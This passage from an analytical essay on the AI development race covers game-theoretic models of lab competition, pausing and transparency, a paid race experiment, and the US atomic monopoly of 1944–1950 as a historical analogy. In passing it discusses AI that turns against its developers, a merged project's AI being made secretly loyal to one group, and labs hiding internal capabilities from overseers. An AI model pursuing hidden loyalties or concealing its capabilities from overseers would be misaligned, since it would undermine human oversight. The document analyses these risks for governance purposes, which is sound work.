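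With N labs, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. For three labs the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, in three parts:

- 0.25% from discounting, because a lab prefers to be paid sooner.
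- 0.50% from shared danger, because a lab counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds.
- 7.5% from the contest, because a head start takes winning odds away from the other labs.

If one rule set the same speed for all the labs, only the first part would remain, and the hurdle would be 33 times lower. Changing the number of labs has a large effect:

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
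|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

By the same formula, a single lab would have a hurdle of 0.25% and behave as labs do under the common rule, taking 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Going from four labs to three cuts the risk by six percentage points, while going from two to one cuts it by 47. Security against weak thieves can achieve only the smaller reductions, because the last rival is the hardest to shut out.

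These figures are illustrations of the model, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project, assumes that three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. With a 25% risk instead, the hurdle falls to 1.7% a month and the contest supplies a little over half of it.

The table also assumes that an extra lab adds no danger if all the labs keep to the same speed. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, Gan's formula gives hurdles of 7.5%, 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.5% for two, three, four and five labs. The pressure on each lab then hardly changes with the number of labs, though the total risk still rises because more labs can cause a disaster. In both versions a new lab has as much computing power as the others, so a thief with less computing power would presumably add less pressure.

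### Fewer pursuers and a fiercer final

People who expect security to calm the race usually reason that it would leave fewer developers close enough behind the leader to overtake it if it slows down. Others expect security to make the race fiercer because it could leave the leader competing with only one or two rivals, each with a good chance of winning everything.

The case for using security to reduce the number of developers chasing the leader is fairly strong, because a leader can't pause for long if it expects a well-equipped thief to have its model within weeks. Preventing theft helps much less when the thief lacks chips or another lab is already close behind.

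The idea that a race gets fiercer simply because only two developers remain has less support. Polborn's model supports it, but the increase from three developers to two was less than half a percentage point in the example. In Gan's model, two labs feel less pressure than three under either assumption about danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms that are level can both pause if their AI isn't too far ahead of what safety research can handle, but that they race if it is.

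If the remaining developers do race harder, the more likely reason is the one Jordan gave, that security makes the prize more valuable by preventing the loser from stealing it. That would apply however many developers remained. The outcome also depends on who they are. Security might shut out a small, reckless regime and leave two cautious labs, or it might shut out only criminals and leave two hostile states.

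### Power in fewer hands

A race with fewer developers can be safer and still end badly if the winner uses its AI to seize power. Levin acknowledges this, even though his example makes theft look harmful. He would probably want more AGI projects if AI were unlikely to turn against its developers and people were likely to use it for coups or invasions. He would also want more if a slight lead didn't give an attacker a huge advantage. He thinks theft matters less if getting from automated AI research to an AI that could cause a global catastrophe takes a lot of computing power.

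Forethought weighs the same trade-off for a merger of all Western AGI projects. A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. It would also pool their computing power, which could lengthen the lead over China and allow a longer pause. But China might merge its own projects in response. And if Western governments had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause even with a longer lead.

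Forethought worries most about what a merged project could do at home. With no competitor selling similar systems, it could keep its best AI for itself. Few outsiders would have the skill to notice if someone had made that AI secretly loyal to one person or group. The project would also work closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent institutions able to resist either of them. Competing labs can expose each other's misconduct, and they have to sell their AI widely to stay in business. Rules could require a single project to sell its AI widely too, but a project that powerful might ignore them.

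Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would be a mistake, mainly because of the risk of a coup. It calls this conclusion very uncertain, and bases it partly on its view that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. The case for fewer developers would look much stronger with Gan's figure of 75%.

Most security measures stop short of merging labs. Keeping Chinese spies out of OpenAI leaves Anthropic and Google DeepMind in business, so Americans have as many suppliers as before. Power becomes more concentrated between countries, because governments that might have copied the best model now have to buy access or do without. It becomes more concentrated within the US only if the cost of security closes labs, or if the government decides it can't protect several of them. Forethought thinks the government could protect several, but admits that its authors aren't security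 experts. All the labs with similar models would need to meet the same standard, because a thief can choose the worst-defended one.

Forethought also suggests ways to limit a leader's power without exposing its newest model. The government could make the leader offer cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the leader sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If effective computing power grows fifteenfold a year, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate, those weights would be about ten months behind. The leader could still take Aschenbrenner's six-month delay and stay ahead of anyone relying on those weights. Open-weight developers already give away models that are about four months behind, so forced sales would matter only if those developers stopped or fell much further behind.

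## When a leader slows down: two models and an experiment

A leader that slows down gives its rivals time to respond, and their response largely determines whether caution is worthwhile. The static race model leaves out this response. In 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in which firms watch each other and adjust. These firms care only about their own profits, so they hold back only when doing so is more profitable.

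### Waiting for safety to catch up

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for labs to pace frontier development. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of alignment research and institutions, rises at a steady speed g, slower than a racing firm. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any time, and the risk generally grows with the firm's distance from the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

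Models that already exist stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. Suppose the leader is three months of full-speed progress above the threshold, and safety advances at half that speed. The leader then has to pause for six months before the danger ends. A follower that was three months behind and kept racing would catch up with the leader halfway through the pause.

Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader lets this happen. It races to a chosen distance above the threshold, or stops at once if it is already far enough above it. It then waits for safety or the follower to catch up. If safety catches up first, the leader advances at the same pace as safety while the follower closes the gap. Once the firms are level, both wait for safety if it is still behind, then advance at its pace.

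The strategy doesn't always lead to a slowdown. If safety is too far behind, waiting for it to catch up would take so long, and be so dangerous in the meantime, that the firms prefer to race. A leader that would have slowed down early on may therefore refuse to later, when the danger is greater.

### Three levels of risk

A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm races and its rival's path doesn't change, the racer's profits grow faster by a larger amount, (1 − g)α.

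Fudenberg and Koh compare these gains with λ, which summarizes the danger of a race. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two gains are 0.5 and 1.

| Risk of a race | λ in the example | What the firms do | Does a leader at the threshold slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
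| Low | Below 0.5 | Both race | No, however long its lead |
| Intermediate | 0.5 to 1 | Both race, or both pace | Only if it expects the follower to pace later and its lead is short enough |
| High | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, but constant racing isn't | Yes, however long its lead |

At intermediate risk, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In the example, λ is 0.9 and the leader is 0.1 ahead. Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader per unit of its current profits. If the leader slows down and the follower does the same after catching up, the formulas give 0.370. If the follower keeps racing, slowing down is worth only 0.340. The leader's decision therefore depends on whether it expects the follower to slow down too.

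A longer lead makes the leader less willing to slow down at this level of risk. The leader benefits from slowing down only once the follower has caught up and both firms move at the safe pace. Until then, its advantage shrinks. With the example's numbers, the formulas imply that the leader slows down if it is less than about 0.29 ahead and races permanently if its lead is larger.

Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that a longer lead allows more safety. In their model, the leader wants only to finish first, so it can use any lead it doesn't need for that to work on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, nobody ever finishes and every bit of lead earns money, so the leader has no lead to spare. A lab that sincerely wants time for safety work probably behaves more like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A lab whose investors expect it to profit from being ahead may behave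 more like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's, and security would then protect a lead that the lab doesn't want to give up.

Theft would change these incentives. If every advance leaked immediately, neither firm could get ahead, and both would want the joint speed that earned them the most, which at intermediate risk is the safe pace. This is a version of Jordan's argument that theft discourages racing, though Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss theft. Their assumptions also make theft look harmless. Only the more capable firm can cause a disaster, so a second copy of a dangerous model adds no risk, even if the thief takes fewer precautions.

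Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that stops pacing gains less speed. More patient firms also have more reason to pace, since the worst risks of a race come later. But if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, each firm may still race because it expects the other to, even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

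So far, each firm has always been able to see the other's capability. Real labs use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which rivals can't see it.

The delay gives a firm time to cheat. Suppose both firms are pacing at half speed and one secretly starts racing. If the delay is six months, the racing firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. The rival can start racing in response, but it can't undo the lead.

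At low risk, pacing fails even without a delay. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough. At high risk, it can survive any delay, because a firm that cheated would fear its own progress. With the same values for profits and safety, and a constant risk above the threshold, the formulas give a longest tolerable delay of 0.09 units of time when λ is 0.6. When λ is 0.9, the more dangerous case, it is 0.61, almost seven times as long.

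Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before they deploy it. They suggest embedding an outside evaluator, such as METR, in each company to track what its unreleased models can do.

A lab can do this without giving anyone its weights. A rival deciding whether to keep pacing needs to know how capable the lab's model is, but it needs the weights only if it wants to run the model itself. An evaluator can test the model under the lab's control and publish the results while the weights stay on a guarded server.

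METR has already tried part of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used the models and how fast they were progressing. METR later published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

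*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that labs report on their internal models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. A lab could cover all four without publishing its weights or training methods. Regulators can't easily collect this information themselves because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, they have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist, so they don't know what to ask for.

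In practice, though, efforts to prevent copying can also hide capabilities, because a lab that worries about distillation has a reason not to release its best model. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers that covered whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One predicted that labs would hold back a large model, partly because of distillation, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs.

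Some interviewees also expected news to get out because insiders leak milestones and the industry tends to boast. Strict security would stop many of the leaks, so a lab that isolates its staff and networks would have to publish more about its capabilities to keep its rivals as well informed as before.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

Publishing a warning about a dangerous capability can also start a race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found evidence of such a capability in its own AI. If the lab publishes a warning, others can prepare, for example by patching vulnerable software. But a competitor can infer from the warning that the lab has probably made progress, and may start its own next training run sooner.

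In Ding's numerical example, the competitor speeds up after 61% of public warnings. Labs that are further ahead have more to lose from this, so only 18% of them publish a warning when they find a danger, compared with 28% of the others. If labs can also warn defenders confidentially, the competitor speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and warnings prevent more than six times as many accidents. The inputs are invented, but the example illustrates how a confidential channel can help.

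The paper opens with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding says public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, is a clearer case of a lab reacting to a rival. The company says it started a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

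Ding's recommendation differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because the competitors in the two models are in different situations. Fudenberg and Koh's competitor is already holding back and wants to know whether it can safely continue to do so. Ding's competitor isn't considering slowing down, so news of progress only gives it something to catch up with. Labs therefore have more reason to publish their capabilities once they have begun to hold back together. Until then, a lab could report its capabilities to an evaluator or regulator in confidence.

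### Who stops first

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tries to explain why firms that would all prefer to stop might fail to.

Two firms start level and advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. The danger comes from developing new capabilities, not from using existing ones, so it ends when both firms have stopped. Until then, a firm that has stopped loses profits to its rival and still faces the danger its rival creates.

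If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race has an upper limit. This is the point where going further would be too dangerous even for a firm whose rival had already stopped. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see it stop and then stop too. In some cases both firms stop before the limit, one after the other.

The longer a firm takes to notice that its rival has stopped, the further behind the rival falls. If news is slow enough, neither firm may be willing to stop first, and they may race until disaster strikes. With faster news, they eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and use the extra time to get ahead. This contest is short if news travels fast, because the firm that holds out gains only a little progress while both remain in danger.

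### Trust and transparency

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational.

In their example, a race has a disaster rate of 1. If the unit of time is a year, that means a 63% chance of disaster each year. Suppose a firm takes two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Their formulas then give three ranges of trust:

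- Below about 9%, no rational firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together at an agreed moment, or they may race forever. Neither would stop first on its own.
- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race on. This limits the chance that two rational firms never stop. At 50% trust, that chance is at most about 4%.

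These thresholds are low only because the technology is so dangerous. With a less dangerous technology, a firm gains less by ending the race, so stopping requires more trust. If the disaster rate fell to 0.6, which is a 45% chance of disaster each year, the firms would need about 38% trust for stopping to be possible.

Transparency can hurt before it helps. Suppose trust is about 8%. If there is an agreed moment to stop, a firm can stop then or keep going until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. If there is no agreed moment, it can stop first or never stop. The table gives the value of each choice for different delays, as a multiple of the firm's current yearly profits.

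| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Stop as agreed | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 4 months | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, waiting for confirmation that its rival has stopped is so dangerous that a firm would rather stop as agreed and hope the rival does too. With a one-year delay, a firm does better to wait, but if both firms wait, neither stops and neither gets confirmation. With a four-month delay, a firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever, because a rational rival will soon follow.

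Even then, two rational firms may never stop. With a four-month delay and so little trust, Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the chance of this is 66%. Trust makes a bigger difference here than the speed of news, and even instant news would reduce the limit only to 30%.

In his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, Clark took the paper as support for sharing and verifying information about AI development, as countries have done in nuclear arms control. The model supports this if the checks are fast or the firms already trust each other. But if the firms barely trust each other, a moderately fast inspection system could be worse than a very slow one.

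When a lab's security keeps out spies, rivals may take longer to learn that the lab has stopped training stronger models, unless it gives them another way to check. An inspector could in principle confirm that the training has stopped without copying any weights.

The model doesn't describe a leader with a protected lead, because the firms start level. Its results also depend on firms being unable to restart once they stop. If they could, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the threat of restarting could hold a rival back, but it could also keep a race going for longer. If finished models stay dangerous, a high but constant risk can't stop the race, because a firm faces it whether or not it stops. A higher risk at every level of capability would even prolong the race, because firms would have less future profit to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect.

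### A race between paid volunteers

Both models assume that firms calculate their best response correctly, which people under pressure might not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race game for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 decisions.

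Each player took the role of a company in a technological race against one other player. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

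Choosing Unsafe put a player's earnings at risk only if that player won. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

| Highest possible risk | Players | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
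| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found practically no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). They had also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it didn't. They added the 10% group after seeing that players weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

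It isn't surprising that people took risks even in the 90% group, since getting slightly ahead was very valuable and not very dangerous. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points, including half the prize. A player who instead chooses Unsafe just once wins outright with 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, for an average of about 99.

### Followers and leaders in the experiment

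Fernández Domingos and Han then looked in the data for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people responded to their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times higher, depending on the statistical model.

Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but this result is less certain. If players who were level chose each option half the time, players one step behind would choose Unsafe about 57% of the time, and players one step ahead about 43%. The effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate was reversed, with those further ahead choosing Unsafe more often.

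Part of the difficulty is that players usually got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders were often the people most willing to take risks from the start. This could hide a real tendency for others to become reckless when they fell behind. To separate the effect of falling behind from players' initial willingness to take risks, the researchers would have had to give some players a head start at random.

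The rules also encouraged followers to take risks. Only a winner or a player who tied could lose their earnings, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and earn 1.4 points more each round without expecting a penalty. If a real follower neglects AI safety, it and everyone else might suffer the consequences. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms hold back because of the risk of a shared disaster, which the experiment did not include.

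Players in this game could not steal an opponent's progress, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time in every group. This is evidence against the idea that protecting a lead is enough to make the leader careful, but only weak evidence, because the players had little reason to be careful and the leads were often tiny. It also gives some support to the worry that a follower who can't copy the leader will take more risks to catch up.

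The experiment can't show whether theft would have made either player safer, because the researchers never varied it. A follow-up could give one player a random head start and let the other copy the leader's position with a known probability. As that probability falls, leaders should choose Safe more often if security works as its supporters hope, while both players should choose Unsafe more often if Jordan is right.

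## What the United States did with its atomic lead, 1944 to 1950

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until August 1949. That four-year lead was twice the longest that Aschenbrenner hopes to use for safety. It was also far longer than any lead in the race experiment, and in a far more dangerous technology. Historians have documented how American leaders used those years.

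### After Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, began as a race against Germany. Chemists in Germany were the first to split uranium, in 1938, and many people believed the Germans might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. But the Germans themselves had concluded before 1943 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos to find out how far they had got. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon, as the museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts. The Americans carried on and tested a bomb eight months later.

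Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He left on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he gives the reasons he heard from colleagues who shared his motive but stayed. Most often, they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists at the laboratory weren't troubled by the question.

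By late 1944 the United States had the kind of lead that allows full safety in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, but the people in charge had other reasons to want a bomb. In March 1944, Groves had said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Curiosity and ambition also motivated them, and those motives remained without a rival.

Secrecy also kept Rotblat's decision from influencing anyone else. Security officers admitted that their file accusing him of spying was worthless, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

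### An offer to share control

Some scientists wanted to use the lead to prevent an arms race. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating international control. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start a race. They proposed sharing the science while keeping manufacturing and military details secret, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

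President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 only that the United States had an unusually destructive weapon. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, once shared Bohr's hopes but gave them up during his research. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), he says Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman told him, though a franker conversation might have left less mistrust. The two governments held no substantive talks about the bomb until June 1946.

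By then the United States had a detailed plan, which a group of experts had written at the request of a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power agency. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages, but would keep working on them until the authority existed. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a big advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

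Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June, made it tougher. His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It also required a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this requirement a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would learn Soviet secrets early while giving up little, and could then abandon the process. The survey would have been especially revealing because the Soviet project's main weakness was a shortage of uranium.

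The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. It would have banned atomic weapons and destroyed all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, at a time when only the United States had any. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Influential Americans had seriously considered giving up their atomic monopoly. But Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope in the idea and, like the Soviets, was negotiating for propaganda. They think the talks would probably have failed anyway because there were so many problems with them. The United States didn't slow its programme to help the talks succeed. That year it tested atomic bombs on naval vessels and invited the countries in the negotiations to send observers.

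### The monopoly years

The US Department of Energy (1993) published the size of the American stockpile. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, but both series show rapid growth after 1947.

| Year | Bombs built | Official stockpile | Gartner's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 235 |
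| 1950 | 264 | 299 | 369 |

On the official figures, the stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, although the Soviet Union had no bomb for most of that time.

American officials also thought they were further ahead than they were. In the autumn of 1945 Groves variously estimated that the Soviets would need between five and 20 years to build a bomb. According to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves had secured 97% of the world's known uranium and had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Several physicists guessed five or six years. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest.

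The United States nearly quadrupled its stockpile in 1948, even though its intelligence service believed its monopoly would probably last about five more years. Fear of being overtaken soon can't explain that buildup. The bombs also helped offset the Soviet army, which Stalin had kept mobilized while the United States demobilized. A lab might likewise keep building stronger models because it wants to use them, even if no competitor is close.

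The United States did show restraint in one respect. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 1994 that the West was not inclined to use its atomic lead for a preventive war or risky expansion. This is some evidence against the fear that whoever gets a powerful technology first will try to dominate everyone else. But it isn't clear that the United States could have dominated the Soviet Union. Holloway mentions a later study by a Russian weapons laboratory, which found that even the roughly 1,000 bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union.

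The monopoly was also less useful in diplomacy than some Americans had hoped. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, turned to international control in late 1945 after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. Stalin had decided to build his own bomb as quickly as possible and, until he had it, to show that he couldn't be intimidated.

### How much time the spies saved

Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets copied that design for their first test. Historians disagree about how much sooner this let them build it:

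- Holloway's estimate is two to three years, though he thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies.
- Richard Rhodes, another historian of the bomb, estimates two years, mainly because spies revealed in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. The Soviets would otherwise have learned this in August 1945, when the Americans published a report on their work.
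- Gordin considers it an open question whether the spies saved any time, because the Soviets checked the stolen information so laboriously. He does think it saved them a lot of uncertainty.

Toby Ord (2022) reports Rhodes's estimate in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* and says that one to two years is a common figure. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Holloway's figure a subjective guess, but a plausible one, since checking a design should be easier than inventing one.

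The disagreement is partly about what delayed the Soviet project. In August 1945 the Soviets didn't know where to get enough uranium. A search party had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Later, problems with the first plutonium production reactor closed it for a year, and the Soviets couldn't use a stolen bomb design until they had plutonium.

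On the other hand, the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium, the alternative material for a bomb, until 1951, so knowing early that plutonium would work was valuable. But Rhodes's two years fall mostly in a period when Holloway thinks the project had about 1,000 people or fewer, compared with more than 600,000 by 1951. Because so few people could have used the information, the true saving may be closer to one year than to three.

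The stolen information didn't make Soviet leaders hurry either. A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow by October 1941, but the German army was approaching and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Even in July 1945, just before the first American test, Soviet leaders felt no urgency, according to an account of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Better security might have delayed the Soviet bomb, but it couldn't have hidden the attack that prompted Stalin to act.

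The case can't be used to test Jordan's argument that the prospect of theft discourages a leader from racing, because the Americans don't seem to have expected the theft. Groves knew more about Soviet spying than most officials, but Gordin finds no sign that he took it into account in his forecasts.

Key ideas reached the Soviets between two months and two years after the breakthroughs. Ord argues that if AI secrets leaked as fast from a lab with the security of Los Alamos, rivals would be just behind and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety. He therefore wants safety research to proceed alongside AI development instead of waiting until the end.

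The American atomic lead lasted four years despite the leaks. The Soviets had to find uranium and build an industry before they could use the secrets they had stolen. Someone who stole algorithmic secrets would also need chips and engineers to use them, but stolen model weights are more like a finished bomb that the thief can copy. The atomic case is therefore a poor guide to how long a lead would last after a theft of weights.

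### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly about four years before the date the CIA had considered most likely. Truman announced the test in September. At the end of January 1950, he announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a far more powerful reaction.

The physicist Edward Teller had worked on the idea of a hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos during the war and organized a conference about it there in April 1946. The government's scientific advisers opposed going ahead, and some thought the weapon would be genocidal. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the Soviet atomic test prompted the United States to build it anyway. The first full-scale American device, tested in November 1952, had a yield of ten megatons, about 500 times the average for the two bombs in the 1945 stockpile.

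The timing of the hydrogen bomb decision is the strongest evidence for protecting a lead. The United States went almost four years after Teller's conference without deciding whether to build the bomb, while it believed it had an atomic monopoly. It chose to build it within five months of losing that monopoly. If spying brought the Soviet test forward by two years, better security might have delayed the American decision by about as long.

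The stockpile figures don't show the same acceleration. The number of bombs more than tripled in both 1948 and 1949, but grew by only about three quarters in 1950. New factories take time to build, so the effects of the Soviet test may have appeared later. By then the Korean War was also driving production.

Whether American restraint would have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb is disputed. The Independent's review of Holloway's book dismisses the idea because Soviet research had its own momentum. Two Soviet groups had been working on designs since 1948, after Fuchs passed on American ideas, and in the summer of 1949 their physicists recommended going further. But Holloway says Beria did not act on the recommendation until Truman's announcement. Beria then asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before the end of February 1950. In his covering letter, Beria wrote that the weapon would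 be difficult and expensive but that the Soviet Union needed it because its enemy would have it.

Both accounts can be right. The Soviets would probably have built a hydrogen bomb eventually, but the American decision made it urgent. The Soviets tested a partial version in August 1953 and a true two-stage weapon in November 1955, three years after the Americans tested theirs.

The end of the American atomic monopoly may also have contributed to the Korean War. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would keep the United States out. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies contributed to this decision even if they did not speed up the Soviet bomb, because they made Stalin more confident of getting one. It adds that the exposure of the spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have made the United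 States less willing to share control.

### Differences from AI

The United States was at war when it learned that Germany had no bomb. That largely explains why it didn't stop developing the bomb in 1944, but not why it built so many after 1947. The bomb had no commercial use, and governments paid for it. Truman could have halted production without losing customers or alarming investors, so in that respect a pause would have been easier for him than for an AI company.

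The biggest difference between the bomb and AI is that nobody expected a bomb to escape its owner's control. The danger came from people using it or from other countries building their own. Aschenbrenner hopes extra time will let the leader in AI work out how to control its own creation, but the United States didn't have that problem with the bomb. Extra time could help it negotiate, but slowing down brought it little benefit unless the Soviets cooperated. An AI lab that feared its own model would have a reason to slow down that American leaders never had, so the American record may make labs look less likely to pause than they are.

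Other differences make the record more worrying. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas AI developers may have to decide whether to pause without having seen a comparable disaster. More nuclear weapons add little to a country's security once it can retaliate after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

They also warn against concluding much from a single case, since one large shock could have changed the outcome. But the history of other weapons gives little reason to expect a different result. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

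## Deterrence by sabotage, and what security does to it

No rival could have stopped the American atomic programme in the 1940s, because its factories were practically out of an enemy's reach. AI data centres are easier targets. Dan Hendrycks (head of the non-profit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that this weakness already restrains the great powers. If one of them made an aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

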